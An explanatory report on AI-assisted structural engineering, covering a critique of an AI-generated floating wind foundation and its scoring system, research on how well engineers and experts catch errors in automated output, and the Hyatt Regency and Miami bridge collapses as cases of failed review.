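Yu and colleagues compared their foundation with TuQiang, a 20 MW demonstration project that more than 200 researchers and engineers worked on for two years. The AI-generated foundation needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1% less than TuQiang's 278. In total, it needs 5,110 tonnes instead of 5,560. The reported cost also falls by 8.1%, from ¥19,800 to ¥18,197 per kilowatt.

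The second saving is probably just the first one again. Multiplying TuQiang's cost by the ratio of the two steel figures gives

19,800 × 255.5 / 278 = 18,197,

which is exactly the reported cost. The researchers seem to have assumed that cost is proportional to steel. If the ¥19,800 includes the turbine or the installation, a lighter hull would not make those 8.1% cheaper.

The steel totals are also hard to compare, because TuQiang is not an all-steel structure and Yu and colleagues give no figures for concrete. Seetao's *The world's largest single floating wind turbine empirical project has been launched* (2026) describes a steel and concrete hybrid that uses more reinforced concrete to save steel. The Zhejiang system's sizing formulas include only steel. An all-steel hull that needs less steel than a hybrid would be a remarkable result, and Yu and colleagues do not explain how their system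 achieved it.

Construction of TuQiang began in May 2026, after many tests on scale models, while the AI-generated foundation is still a concept. Detailed design tends to add steel, for example in stiffeners and local reinforcement. If it adds more than 8.8% (278 / 255.5 − 1), the AI-generated foundation loses its advantage over TuQiang's current figure.

TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation are among the paper's authors. They know the baseline well, but they also have a stake in the comparison. TuQiang is one of the projects the team used to calibrate the system's scoring, so the AI started with the result of those two years of human work as a benchmark and did not replace that work.

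No one knows how either foundation behaves in a typhoon. The builders planned to finish TuQiang by the end of 2026 and then test it at sea for at least six months, according to Seetao's *The world's largest anti typhoon floating unit "Tuqiang" has been launched* (2025). The highest wave expected at its site in 50 years is 23 m. Yu and colleagues accept that their design would need the same kind of full-scale test.

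### Can the score stand in for a regulator?

The paper's larger claim is that the Automated Reviewer can now screen thousands of designs on its own, leaving certification for the final choice. Yu and colleagues call the system's threshold "a faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment".

The score is a weighted average of five marks out of 100. Steel per megawatt counts for 30%, cost for 25%, and capacity, constructability and fatigue life for 15% each. A design needs at least 85 overall and at least 60 in each category.

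Of these five, only fatigue clearly appears among the questions that CCS asked. A very safe but expensive foundation that gets 60 for steel and cost and 100 for everything else scores 0.55 × 60 + 0.45 × 100 = 78, so the Automated Reviewer rejects it. A cheap one that gets the minimum of 60 for fatigue and 100 for everything else scores 94, though a classification society would have more questions about it than about the first. The score is a reasonable measure of how competitive a design is, but a regulator does not judge competitiveness.

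The system tests strength, tilt, resonance and fatigue separately with its solvers, and only designs that pass all four tests can become final candidates. The approval is more likely due to those tests than to the 91 points.

The threshold also counts against the claim. The team set it at 85, the 90th percentile of reference projects that had already passed regulatory review, so about nine in ten approved projects score too low. The threshold may be a good way to pick an outstanding design, but it is a poor predictor of approval.

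#### The comparison with 11 existing projects

To support the claim, the researchers scored 11 real floating wind projects a second time, using rules from the Norwegian society DNV. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.717, where 1 means the projects ranked in the same order and 0 means the orders were unrelated. With only 11 projects, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

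The researchers produced both sets of scores themselves, so the comparison involves no regulator's judgement. The three DNV documents they used cover loads, stability and simulation, and it is unclear how those could yield a mark for cost. The larger gap is that the 11 projects include no rejected design, so the comparison cannot show whether the scores separate acceptable designs from unacceptable ones.

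Yu and colleagues also report "high agreement" for 89% of projects, but no number of projects out of 11 gives 89%. Ten would be 91% and nine would be 82%. Eight out of nine is 89%, and the correlation points to nine projects too. The formula for a rank correlation without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of projects and d is the difference between a project's two ranks. The sum Σd² is always an even number. For 11 projects, the nearest possible values are 0.718 and 0.709. For nine, a sum of 34 gives exactly 0.717.

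The researchers may therefore have left two projects out, perhaps for lack of data. But all 11 projects could also give these figures, since tied ranks could produce 0.717 and 49 of the 55 individual marks would also be 89%. If two projects were left out, and they had the worst disagreements, their omission would inflate both statistics.

The definition of high agreement is also generous. Both scores must be at least 60 and no more than 15 points apart. The system's grade B runs from 70 to 85, so any two scores within that grade count as high agreement, even if the two methods rank the projects in opposite orders.

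#### What one approval can prove

The researchers' other evidence is the approval itself. Suppose that a share p of such designs would pass. The chance that a single submission passes is then also p. Even if p were only 5%, one submission in twenty would succeed, so a single pass shows with 95% confidence only that the pass rate exceeds 5%. If n designs all pass, the lower limit is 0.05 to the power 1/n:

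| Designs submitted, all approved | Pass rate exceeds (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

An engineer who has studied the solver results may reasonably expect a pass rate much higher than 5%. That confidence comes from those results, and the single approval adds little to it.

Even 59 approvals would not validate the threshold if every design scored about 91. The team submitted nothing near or below 85, and a foundation that scored 70 might also have passed. CCS issues its certificate once the applicant has resolved every question, so the outcome depends partly on how willing the team is to revise. A proper test would be to send CCS designs with a wide range of scores, without revealing the scores, and count the serious objections to each first submission. That would be expensive, but even ten designs would be far more informative than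 one.

The planned search through thousands of candidates makes an untested score riskier. Suppose 10 candidates in 1,000 contain a modelling error that makes them look lighter than a safe hull could be. Steel and the cost that follows from it make up 55% of the score, so those ten will tend to rank near the top, and errors that affect 1% of all candidates could affect a much larger share of the winners. The final choice still goes to a classification society, so the likely result is a wasted application rather than an unsafe platform, as long as the panel is at least as sceptical of the winner as it would be of a human design.

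### What the reviewers changed, and who answers for the rest

During the review, the CCS panel asked questions and proposed optimisations, and the team responded with "supplementary analyses and design revisions". Yu and colleagues do not list the revisions or say whether the system or the researchers made them. They also do not say whether the figure of 255.5 tonnes per megawatt is for the foundation before or after the review.

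The Automated Reviewer had given the design 91 points before the panel saw it, so any real fault the panel found was one the tool had missed. If the panel only wanted clearer explanations, the system did well, but if it wanted thicker steel or different mooring lines, the certificate is evidence that the human review was necessary. A list of the revisions would show which kind the panel wanted, and it should be easy to compile from the system's log, at least for changes made inside the system.

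The paper says that the engineer who submits the design keeps ultimate accountability, and it describes the AI as a "computational collaborator", not a legal author. The team was prepared to withdraw its application if the certificate would have obscured the AI's role, a stricter standard of disclosure than NSPE's board set for Engineer A.

People still have to do all the detailed design and construction. The system does not produce weld maps, inspection schedules or plans for lifting the parts in the yard, and it cannot organise the wave-tank tests needed to study breaking waves. Even full classification by CCS would leave responsibility with the owner.

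The detailed design engineers would start from a hull whose layout and proportions a program had chosen, so they would not meet NSPE's definition of responsible charge. The Zhejiang system partly remedies this by letting an expert inspect the results, change the priorities or fix parts of the design between phases. These reviews are optional, so an owner who wants someone to answer for the finished foundation should make them compulsory and have the future detailed designer attend.

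## How often human reviewers catch a machine's errors

A compulsory review helps only if the reviewer notices what is wrong, and the safety factors in a design code are not meant to compensate for missed errors. The factors of 1.35 and 1.5 on the footbridge's loads allow for ordinary variation in weights and crowds. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023) point out in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* that they do not include uncertainty from human error. Many of the studies reviewed in the paper attribute 60–90% of structural failures to human error.

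Most measurements of engineers checking designs predate language models, and recent experiments with AI advice tested pathologists, cadets and members of the public. Applying either to an engineer reviewing an AI system's beam calculation takes some guesswork.

### How engineers say they find errors

James Hanson, a professor of civil engineering in Indiana, interviewed 35 practising structural engineers, with a median of eight years' experience, about times when a result had turned out to be unreasonable. In an early report on the interviews, *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2006), Hanson counted 67 specific errors and 20 examples of common ones, and sorted them by how the engineers found them.

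| How the error came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| Comparing two approaches, such as a hand calculation and computer results | 23 |
| Previous experience of a similar project | 22 |
| In the field, during or after construction | 14 |
| Rules of thumb for member sizes | 7 |
| Tracing the path of the loads to the foundation | 5 |
| Other, or not remembered | 16 |

Hanson's *Blinded by the Byte* reports 71 specific errors. Engineers found nearly a fifth of them in the field, the most expensive place to find an error. They found two-fifths using skills they had been taught.

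The interviews cannot give a detection rate, because engineers cannot describe errors they never found. Of the 67 errors in the early report, a second person was involved in finding 39, and engineers found the other 28 in their own work. If an AI system writes the calculation, no engineer has been through it line by line before the checker gets it, so there may be nobody to catch errors like those 28. Hanson's *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results* (2020) concludes that designers should share responsibility for quality control with reviewers. A firm that uses an AI designer therefore needs to decide who takes on the designer's share of that responsibility.

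### What an extra check would have caught

In the 1970s, Matousek and Schneider studied structural failures in Europe using insurers' files, published reports and information from engineering firms and contractors. The Ship Structure Committee's *Role of Human Error in Design, Construction, and Reliability of Marine Structures* (1994), a review for a group of North American shipping agencies, summarises their results. An additional control could have detected 32% of the mistakes. Another 33% could have been found during planning and 17% during construction. The remaining 18% probably would not have been found in time.

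The 32% is a share of the errors that had already passed whatever checks the project had, not of all errors. If a design starts with 100 errors and the normal check finds 80, an extra check that finds 32% of the remaining 20 removes about six more. The investigators also knew what had failed, so they knew where a checker should have looked.

Studies of failures are more useful for showing which kinds of error get through. Eldukair and Ayyub reviewed 604 failures in the United States between 1975 and 1986, mostly major ones reported in the engineering news. Mistakes in design calculations were a primary cause in only 2.5% of them. Inadequate loads were a primary cause in 45% and inadequate connections in 47% (a failure can have several causes).

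Melchers, an Australian researcher, explained this by arguing that engineers or their colleagues usually find calculation blunders. The most serious design errors come from misconceptions about loads and structural behaviour, and from too little attention to joints and supports. The footbridge's loose deck is an error of this kind. A reviewer who spends the available hour repeating an AI system's arithmetic is therefore looking for the errors least likely to make the bridge collapse.

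### What checkers caught in surveys

Stewart and Melchers came closer to measuring detection directly. Between 1982 and 1987 they sent questionnaires to Australian building design firms and studied engineers checking their own work, checking someone else's work in detail, and judging a design at a glance. The Ship Structure Committee's review reports the main results.

In detailed checks of someone else's work, the errors included wrong calculations, values misread from tables and loads in the wrong direction. The share of errors found rose with time along an S-shaped curve. Checkers spent the first minutes mostly working out what the designer had done, then found many of the errors, and after that extra time added little. For the tasks in the survey, they had found about 80% of the errors after 30 to 40 minutes. Larger errors were easier to find.

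By contrast, engineers who checked their own work were better at finding small slips than large errors, and they did not find their own misconceptions. They seldom seemed to doubt a design decision they had made deliberately.

Both groups had far more trouble with omissions. Checkers were less than a tenth as effective at catching a step the designer had left out as at catching one the designer had done wrong. The footbridge calculation, for example, has no check for sideways buckling, and a missing check is harder to notice than a strange number.

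In one test, 105 practising engineers judged at a glance whether each of 11 simple beams was adequate for its load. More experienced engineers were no better at telling whether a beam was safe, although they were better at telling whether a safe beam was oversized. This casts doubt on relying on a senior engineer's quick look before signing. However, the test may be unfair to experienced engineers, because judging a simple beam with a given load requires little knowledge of sites and construction, where experience should help most.

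*Checking Models in Structural Design* (1989), Stewart and Melchers' journal paper on the surveys, calls the data limited and the results preliminary. The 80% figure is best treated as a rough guide to what a competent checker can do with half an hour and a well-defined task.

#### Noticing an error is not the same as fixing it

A reviewer may also notice an error without getting it corrected. The Ship Structure Committee illustrates this with the design of an offshore platform that passes a lead engineer, an engineering manager and the constructor. The probabilities are expert guesses, not measurements. For a gross and serious error, the three notice it with probabilities of 45%, 80% and 70%, so the chance that at least one of them does is

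1 − 0.55 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.97.

The correction then succeeds 90% of the time, so the review removes about 87% of such errors. For a mild error of judgement, the probabilities are 5%, 30% and 1%. At least one person notices it 34% of the time, but the correction succeeds in only 20% of those cases, because the designer may defend a debatable choice and nobody wants to delay the project over it. The review therefore removes about 7% of these errors.

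An AI designer could improve this second step. It can redo a calculation in minutes and has no reputation to protect, so there is less reason to let a doubtful assumption stand, but the reviewer still has to question the assumption first.

### Experts who had seen the AI's answer

People who check a machine's work are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

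Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 trained pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task while seeing an AI system's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

The AI's advice improved the medical experts' performance overall, but in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but did not make these switches more frequent. Earlier studies in other medical fields found switching rates of 6% to 11%.

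The 7% leaves out cases in which the expert was wrong both times, and it depends on how often the AI gave bad advice, so it does not mean that the experts caught 93% of the AI's errors. The share of wrong AI answers that reviewers accept would be more useful to an engineering firm. A meta-analysis that Rosbach and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring this. It found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of an incorrect clinical decision by 26%.

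The pathologists also moved towards the AI's figure when they did not adopt it completely. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice,

w = (F − I) / (A − I),

where I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final answer. A pathologist who first says 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. In earlier research, people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and family doctors using AI to assess cancer risk moved 54%. With a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and for more when time was short.

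Averaging two estimates can be sensible for a percentage of cells, since independent errors partly cancel, but it makes no sense for the footbridge beam. A checker who gets a utilisation of 1.62 and then sees the AI's 0.73 should not settle for 1.18, because the deck either restrains the top flange or it does not. The gap between the two numbers is the most valuable information in the review, and the checker should find out what causes it.

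The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when they had a favourable view of AI, or when correcting it took extra effort. Many review forms discourage rejection in the same way, because a reviewer can approve a sheet with one tick but must explain a rejection in writing.

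Software testing is probably the closest professional parallel to checking calculations, but the research there is still theoretical. Enoiu (2026), in *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing*, lists 12 ways a tester might rely too much on AI agents that write and run tests. The paper has no participants or measurements. Two of the 12 apply well to engineering: a reviewer may accept a summary of the results without looking at what the agent skipped, or may assume that the agent will ask for help when it needs it.

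None of these studies had engineers review AI-made structural calculations. The closest is the study by Rodrigues and colleagues, in which an engineer judged AI-designed mechanical parts to test the team's measuring program. The 80% figure from Australia and the 7% figure from pathology are therefore the best available starting points, but neither is an estimate of how many errors a chartered engineer would find in an AI agent's footbridge design.

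### Does expertise protect the reviewer?

There is some evidence that people with relevant training resist bad advice better than the general public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

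Cadets are trainees, though, and only 45% of those invited completed the survey. West Point teaches them about both AI and warfare, so the experiment cannot separate familiarity with the task from familiarity with the technology. The pathology results were similar. Experts relied less on the AI if they had more professional experience or were more confident in their unaided answers, but relied on it more if they were more confident while using it.

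*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined 37 studies of people using AI to make sense of data. Some found automation bias and others found little or none, and they also disagreed on whether experts in the field show it. This may be partly because some overloaded users accept whatever the AI recommends, while others stop using it.

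A reviewer who relies less on the AI must also be more accurate than the AI on the point in dispute. In the Australian survey, experience did not help engineers tell a safe beam from an unsafe one. A sceptical senior engineer with poor judgement would reject good designs as well as bad ones. Expertise probably helps most in catching errors when the reviewer has information that the AI lacked, such as how the deck panels sit.

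### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

Review may get harder as AI systems improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. People who have accepted hundreds of correct answers in a row have little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

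Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI system produces 100 calculations, 10 of which are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, leaving two. A few years later, the firm uses a better system for 1,000 calculations, and only 1% are wrong. That is again ten errors, but if the reviewer now catches only 30% of them, seven remain.

Each calculation has become safer, since the share that is wrong after review has fallen from 2% to 0.7%. The firm as a whole nevertheless sends out more than three times as many errors. In general, the number of errors left is

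N × p × (1 − d),

where N is the number of calculations, p the share that is wrong and d the share of errors that the reviewer catches. If N grows as fast as p shrinks, everything depends on d.

#### A reviewer who doubts themselves

A reviewer could also become less effective without being lazy. Suppose the reviewer makes a quick independent estimate for each of 1,000 calculations and gets 5% of the estimates wrong. If the AI gets 10% of the calculations wrong, the reviewer correctly disagrees with it about 95 times (0.95 × 100) and wrongly disagrees about 45 times (0.05 × 900). About two thirds of the disagreements are then due to AI errors.

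When the AI is wrong in only 1% of 1,000 calculations, the reviewer correctly disagrees about 9.5 times and wrongly disagrees about 49.5 times, so about five out of six disagreements are the reviewer's own mistake. After a few months of tracing discrepancies back to their own slips, a reasonable reviewer will start to assume that the next one is a slip too, even though the other sixth of the disagreements includes nearly all the AI's errors.

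#### The hours available

The fall from 80% to 30% in the example is invented, but lack of time alone could cause a fall at least as large. At 35 minutes each, 100 checks take about 58 hours. If the firm allows the same 58 hours for 1,000 calculations, each gets three and a half minutes.

Some researchers have modelled the detection of errors as an exponential function of checking time, according to Ren and colleagues. Fitted to the Australian figure of 80% after 35 minutes, such a function gives the share caught after t minutes as

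d = 1 − 0.2^(t/35).

After three and a half minutes, the checker would have found only 15% of the errors, leaving eight or nine of the ten. The S-shaped curve that Stewart and Melchers proposed would probably give an even lower figure, because the checker would still be working out what the calculation is about. The fit is crude and based on a single data point, but it suggests that 30% is too high for a reviewer with ten times the work and no extra hours.

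Smaller design teams could make this worse. IStructE warns that if AI reduces the number of people in a team, each remaining engineer is likely to carry a heavier burden and have fewer colleagues to turn to.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Lind concluded in 1986 that there was virtually no objective data on how well measures against human error work. There is still little evidence on how to keep reviewers of AI attentive, though some measures are better supported than others.

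#### Limiting the volume

The strongest case is for giving reviewers enough time. In the Australian surveys, detection rose with checking time, and in the pathology experiment, a time limit made the errors caused by bad advice larger. A firm could use this to plan reviewers' hours. At 35 minutes per check, an engineer who reviews for 35 hours a week can do 60 full checks, though few people could concentrate on checking for that long.

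If the AI produces more work than reviewers can check fully, the firm has to choose what to check fully. Essunger and Östlund, whose work the Ship Structure Committee also summarises, found that gross errors are too rare for random checks to discover reliably. They advised concentrating checks on errors that would cause a severe failure and on points where responsibility passes from one party to another. For a footbridge, for example, an engineer would fully check the main beams and their restraint, while a software verifier would check the handrail posts. The firm has to limit how much work it accepts from its AI system, because limiting only the amount reviewed would let the rest go out unchecked.

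#### Estimating first

An engineer who writes down an expected answer before opening the AI's result has something to compare it with. Hanson's engineers found errors most often by comparison, which is indirect evidence that this helps. In the pathology experiment, every expert gave an independent answer in the first round, but some still abandoned a correct one when the AI's answer differed. However, those first answers were at least two weeks old by then, and there was no group without a first estimate, so the experiment does not show whether a fresh, written one would help.

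The choice of what to estimate also matters. Hanson's article gives a rule of thumb that a steel beam's depth is about 1/24 of its span, which for the footbridge is 8,000 / 24 = 333 mm. Like the hand calculation of the bending moment, this gives the same answer whether or not the deck restrains the beam, so the estimate should include a sketch of the supports and restraints. The step takes a few minutes, so it is worth adopting even on weak evidence, as long as the firm also requires an explanation for every large difference.

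#### Planting known errors

A firm can also plant known errors in the calculations without telling the reviewer where they are. If it plants errors in 50 of the 1,000 calculations, in addition to the ten that are really wrong, the reviewer meets an error in 6% of the calculations instead of 1%. Lyell and Coiera found that people were more alert with automation that was less consistently right. This suggests that planting errors should help, but the finding does not come from a trial of planted errors.

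The better argument for planting errors is that it lets the firm measure the reviewer's detection rate. If the reviewer finds 30 of the 50, the estimated rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. The firm would then expect the reviewer to have missed about four of the ten real errors. Without the planted errors, it would know how many errors the reviewer found but not how many there were.

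The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble real ones, and Schweidtmann's results show how much it depends on who writes them. If a firm plants only wrong digits, it will learn only how well its reviewers find wrong digits. It should also include false assumptions and missing checks, ideally taken from its own past mistakes, and it must keep a list of the planted errors so that someone removes them all before the design leaves the office.

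#### Checklists

Hanson used the interviews to write ten questions for reviewers. They include whether the deflected shape and the bending moments look as expected and whether the building weighs what it should. Another, which applies directly to the loose deck, is whether the connection details match the assumptions in the analysis.

Hanson proposed the list but did not test whether reviewers who use it find more errors. It probably helps somewhat, because omissions are hard to notice and a checklist reminds the reviewer what should be there. But it doesn't help with omissions it doesn't cover, and a hurried reviewer can tick the boxes without checking the design. Requiring a short answer instead of a tick, such as "bolted to the top flange every 500 mm, drawing 12", would help. Given the annotation experiment, the form should also require about as much writing to approve a calculation as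 to reject it.

### Reviewers who have never done the calculation

Most of today's checkers learned to judge results by producing them. If AI systems take over the calculations that graduates used to do, the next generation may have to review kinds of work they have never done. In 1986 the engineer Franz Knoll raised a similar worry about computers, which he described as "the ultimate fool". He called it a "capital mistake" to free students from analysing structures by hand.

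Teachers and employers still complain that young engineers trust the computer too much. Hanson studied whether teaching can change this, using a multiple-choice test in which students pick the most reasonable result and justify their choice. Practising engineers picked the right answer almost twice as often as students who had taken a traditional course.

Hanson then spent 14 years teaching students the methods that the interviewed engineers used. The trained students closed much of the gap with practitioners in picking the right answer. Students in the compulsory course justified their choices almost as well as the practitioners, and students in a later elective course justified theirs better than the practitioners did.

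Review skills therefore do not have to come from decades of practice. The result has limits, because the same person designed the course and the test, and students who choose an elective in structural analysis are probably keener than average. These students were also learning structural analysis at the time, so the experiment shows that teaching people to judge results adds to their training in analysis, but not that it can replace it.

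IStructE's suggestion to withhold AI tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown competence is consistent with this evidence, though nobody has tested it. Under a complete ban, however, juniors would not learn what an AI system's mistakes look like. As a compromise, the graduate could design the 8 m beam by hand, submit the result, and only then open the AI's version and explain every difference. This takes perhaps an hour or two per calculation, so a firm could do it for a sample of its work, and the graduate would practise both calculating and comparing.

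IStructE does not specify how a junior engineer should demonstrate competence. Years in the job are a poor measure if experience does not improve judgements of safety. A more direct test would be to have the engineer review past calculations with known errors. In at least a few of these, the numbers should all be correct but a necessary check should be missing.

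## Two collapses that review did not prevent: Kansas City 1981 and Miami 2018

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. Their design lacked a necessary check, so it would make a good test for a junior reviewer. On 15 March 2018, an unfinished footbridge in Miami collapsed onto a busy road. Its peer review had left out the joint that failed. Neither case involved AI, but federal investigators examined both in enough detail to show what each reviewer had looked at.

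### One hanger rod or two

The walkways crossed the hotel's atrium one above the other, at the fourth and second floors. Steel rods hung from the roof and passed through cross beams under the walkways, and a nut and washer beneath each beam held it up. According to the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), the drawings the city approved showed continuous rods, each running from the roof through a fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam below.

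The steel fabricator then prepared shop drawings, which show the workshop how to make each part. The drawings replaced each continuous rod with two. One ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the other hung from that beam, 102 mm further in, and held up the second-floor beam.

Let P be the design load that one walkway puts on one connection, which was 90 kN. With a continuous rod, the nut under the fourth-floor beam supports only that beam's load, P, because the second-floor load passes up the rod without touching the beam. With two rods, the lower rod also pulls down on the fourth-floor beam with a force P. For the beam to stay still, the nut under it has to push up with

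R = P + P = 2P,

or 181 kN by the Bureau's figures. It is like two people on a rope. If each grips the rope, each pair of hands holds one person. If the lower person hangs from the upper one's ankles instead, the rope carries the same weight as before, but the upper person's hands now hold two.

The Bureau built copies of the connection and loaded them until they failed. The table compares the results with the strength the building code required, which was the design load times a safety factor of 1.67.

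| Fourth-floor connection | One continuous rod (as approved) | Two rods (as built) |
|---|---|---|
| Force in the rod above the beam | 2P | 2P |
| Design load on the connection | P = 90 kN | 2P = 181 kN |
| Strength required | 151 kN | 302 kN |
| Average strength estimated from tests | 91 kN | 83 kN |
| Required strength divided by actual strength | 1.7 | 3.6 |

The last row can be read as a utilisation, so both versions fail. The approved detail already had only about 60% of the required strength, and the change of rods made the connection far worse. The third-floor walkway hung from its own rods, so the change did not double the load on its connections. It stayed up, although those connections had only about 53% of the required strength.

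The approved version would probably have survived that evening. The Bureau estimated that at most 63 people were on the two walkways. The most heavily loaded connection had an estimated strength of 81 kN and carried up to 95 kN, of which 84 kN was the walkways' own weight. The hotel had been open for about a year with walkways that could barely hold themselves up, so that period of normal use was no evidence that the design was sound.

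### Three stamps and no calculation

The shop drawings carried the review stamps of the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect. The engineering.com account *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* dates the change to the rods to January and February 1979, during "disputed communications" between the engineers and the fabricator, Havens Steel Company.

None of the three stamps can have been based on a proper calculation of the connection, because such a calculation would have shown that even the approved version was unacceptable. A fabricator who receives a drawing of a connection may assume that the engineer has calculated it, while the engineer may assume that the fabricator will do so when working out the details. Each then takes the other's drawing as confirmation.

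A reviewer who compared the two drawings would have found the same beams, the same nuts and nearly the same rods. The difference shows up only when someone draws the fourth-floor beam on its own and marks the forces on it. That takes about a minute, but the reviewer first has to realize that splitting a rod could matter.

Checks during construction were unlikely to help either. The Bureau concluded that materials and workmanship played no significant role, so an inspector looking for poor steel or missing washers would not have found the cause.

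### Can the engineer who seals rely on someone else's work?

Missouri's licensing board began disciplinary proceedings in 1984 against two engineers, Duncan and Gillum, and the firm GCE. As STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* recounts, the tribunal sat for 27 days and issued 442 pages of findings. It found all three grossly negligent, and they lost their licences.

The engineers appealed, arguing that "gross negligence" was too vague a standard and that none of their shortcomings was serious enough on its own to meet it. The Missouri Court of Appeals rejected both arguments and upheld the discipline in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Judge Smith, 1988). An engineer in Missouri therefore cannot escape discipline just by showing that each lapse, taken separately, fell short of gross negligence.

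Engineers usually cite the judgment for its ruling on relying on others' work. Under Missouri's licensing law, the engineer who seals the plans is responsible for them, and a custom of leaving connections to the fabricator cannot change that. The engineer may still have the fabricator calculate a connection, but must make sure that the calculation has been done and that the result is sound.

The engineer of record used a similar defence before his professional society, arguing that everyone in the design process was responsible for their own part (ASCE, 2007). The society's conduct committee decided that the seal made him responsible for every element of the structural design, and recommended expelling him. The board instead suspended his membership for three years, finding him "vicariously responsible", meaning responsible for what others had done, but not guilty of gross negligence or unprofessional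 conduct. The state and the society disagreed about how badly he had behaved, but neither accepted that the fabricator's involvement cleared him.

Relying on Havens Steel was no defence, even though the company had its own engineers and its own duties. An engineer who seals an AI agent's connection details without checking them should have no defence either, and perhaps has an even weaker excuse, because the agent has no licence to lose.

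Professional discipline does not settle who pays damages, however. Civil litigants often cite the case to argue that a seal alone creates a duty beyond the ordinary standard of care, according to the legal reference text *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability*. *Legacy of the Kansas City Hyatt Tragedy*, a retrospective published in an ASCE journal two decades after the collapse, still listed as a fundamental issue the question of whether design responsibility can be delegated.

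### The joint in Miami

Unlike the engineers in Kansas City, those who designed the Miami bridge had an outside checker to rely on. The bridge was to link Florida International University with the neighbouring city of Sweetwater. The builder, MCM, hired FIGG Bridge Engineers to design it, and FIGG hired another firm, Louis Berger, for an independent peer review. The main span fell onto a road with six lanes open to traffic, killing six people and injuring ten.

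The span was a concrete truss 53 m long, with a deck at the bottom, a canopy at the top and a single row of struts down the middle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found no other bridge like it. The NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) traces the collapse to the joint at the north end where a sloping strut, member 11, and an upright, member 12, met the deck.

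Workers had cast the deck first and the struts later, on top of the hardened concrete. The surface between the two pours is a plane along which the struts can slide. If the force in member 11 is N and its angle to the deck is θ, that force has two effects on the joint:

- N sin θ presses the surfaces together, which helps.
- N cos θ pushes the strut along the surface, towards the end of the bridge.

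The joint resists sliding through friction and through steel bars that cross the surface. With the values that FIGG chose, the formula in the American bridge code becomes

resistance = 0.9 × (S + C),

where S is the pull that the bars can provide and C is the permanent force pressing the surfaces together. (The code also sets upper limits.) The joint passes if this resistance exceeds the sliding force.

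FIGG got both sides of the comparison wrong. The sliding force was nearly twice what the design team had calculated. The team had built four computer models of the bridge in different conditions, and the model of the finished bridge gave the largest sliding forces for the joints at the ends. But FIGG designed every joint on the main span using results from two other models. Anyone who compared the firm's own results would have had reason to question that choice.

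The error in the resistance is less obvious. Multiplying the permanent load by 1.35 is cautious on the English footbridge, because that load bends the beam. At the Miami joint, the bridge's weight also pressed the surfaces together, which added to the resistance. FIGG multiplied this helpful force by 1.25, so if the weight pressed with 1,000 kN, the calculation used 1,250 kN. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which checked the design after the collapse, considered 1.0 the highest justifiable factor and strongly recommended 0.90.

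The bridge code lists 0.90 as the minimum factor for permanent load but does not explicitly require it for this type of joint. A software verifier that enforced only explicit rules could have accepted 1.25. An engineer who asked whether the weight was helping or hurting would have been more likely to find the mistake.

The drawings also did not match the calculation. FIGG used a friction value for hardened concrete that had been roughened to a depth of about 6 mm. The drawings specified this roughening for some other connections, but not for those between the struts and the deck. Florida's standard specification did require it, but investigators found that nobody had intentionally roughened the surface. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB cited the calculation errors and not the smooth surface. Still, a checker under the National Highways procedure has to look for this type of mismatch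 when comparing calculations with drawings.

Licensed engineers at FIGG signed and checked these calculations, so the errors got past the firm's own check as well.

### What the peer reviewer was paid to examine

Florida's transport department put the bridge in its category 2, which covers new or unusual designs and requires an independent peer review. Under the department's manual, the reviewer has to verify the design using different programs and processes from the designer's, confirm the assumptions and results, and look for fatal flaws in how the contractor will build it.

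FIGG originally planned to have another of its own offices do the review. In June 2016 the department told FIGG that it needed a separate firm, and FIGG asked for bids. Louis Berger offered a review with its own computer models for $110,000 and warned that a lower fee might mean less effort. Two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000.

The final fee was $61,000, about 45% less than Louis Berger had first asked. According to ENR's *Final Collapse Report Details Miami Bridge Team's Failures*, FIGG told the reviewer that the scope was unchanged and never authorised anything less than a full review. Louis Berger nonetheless did not evaluate the joints where the struts met the deck and canopy, or consider the stages of construction. Its reviewer told investigators that he knew he should have examined both, but there was not enough money or time.

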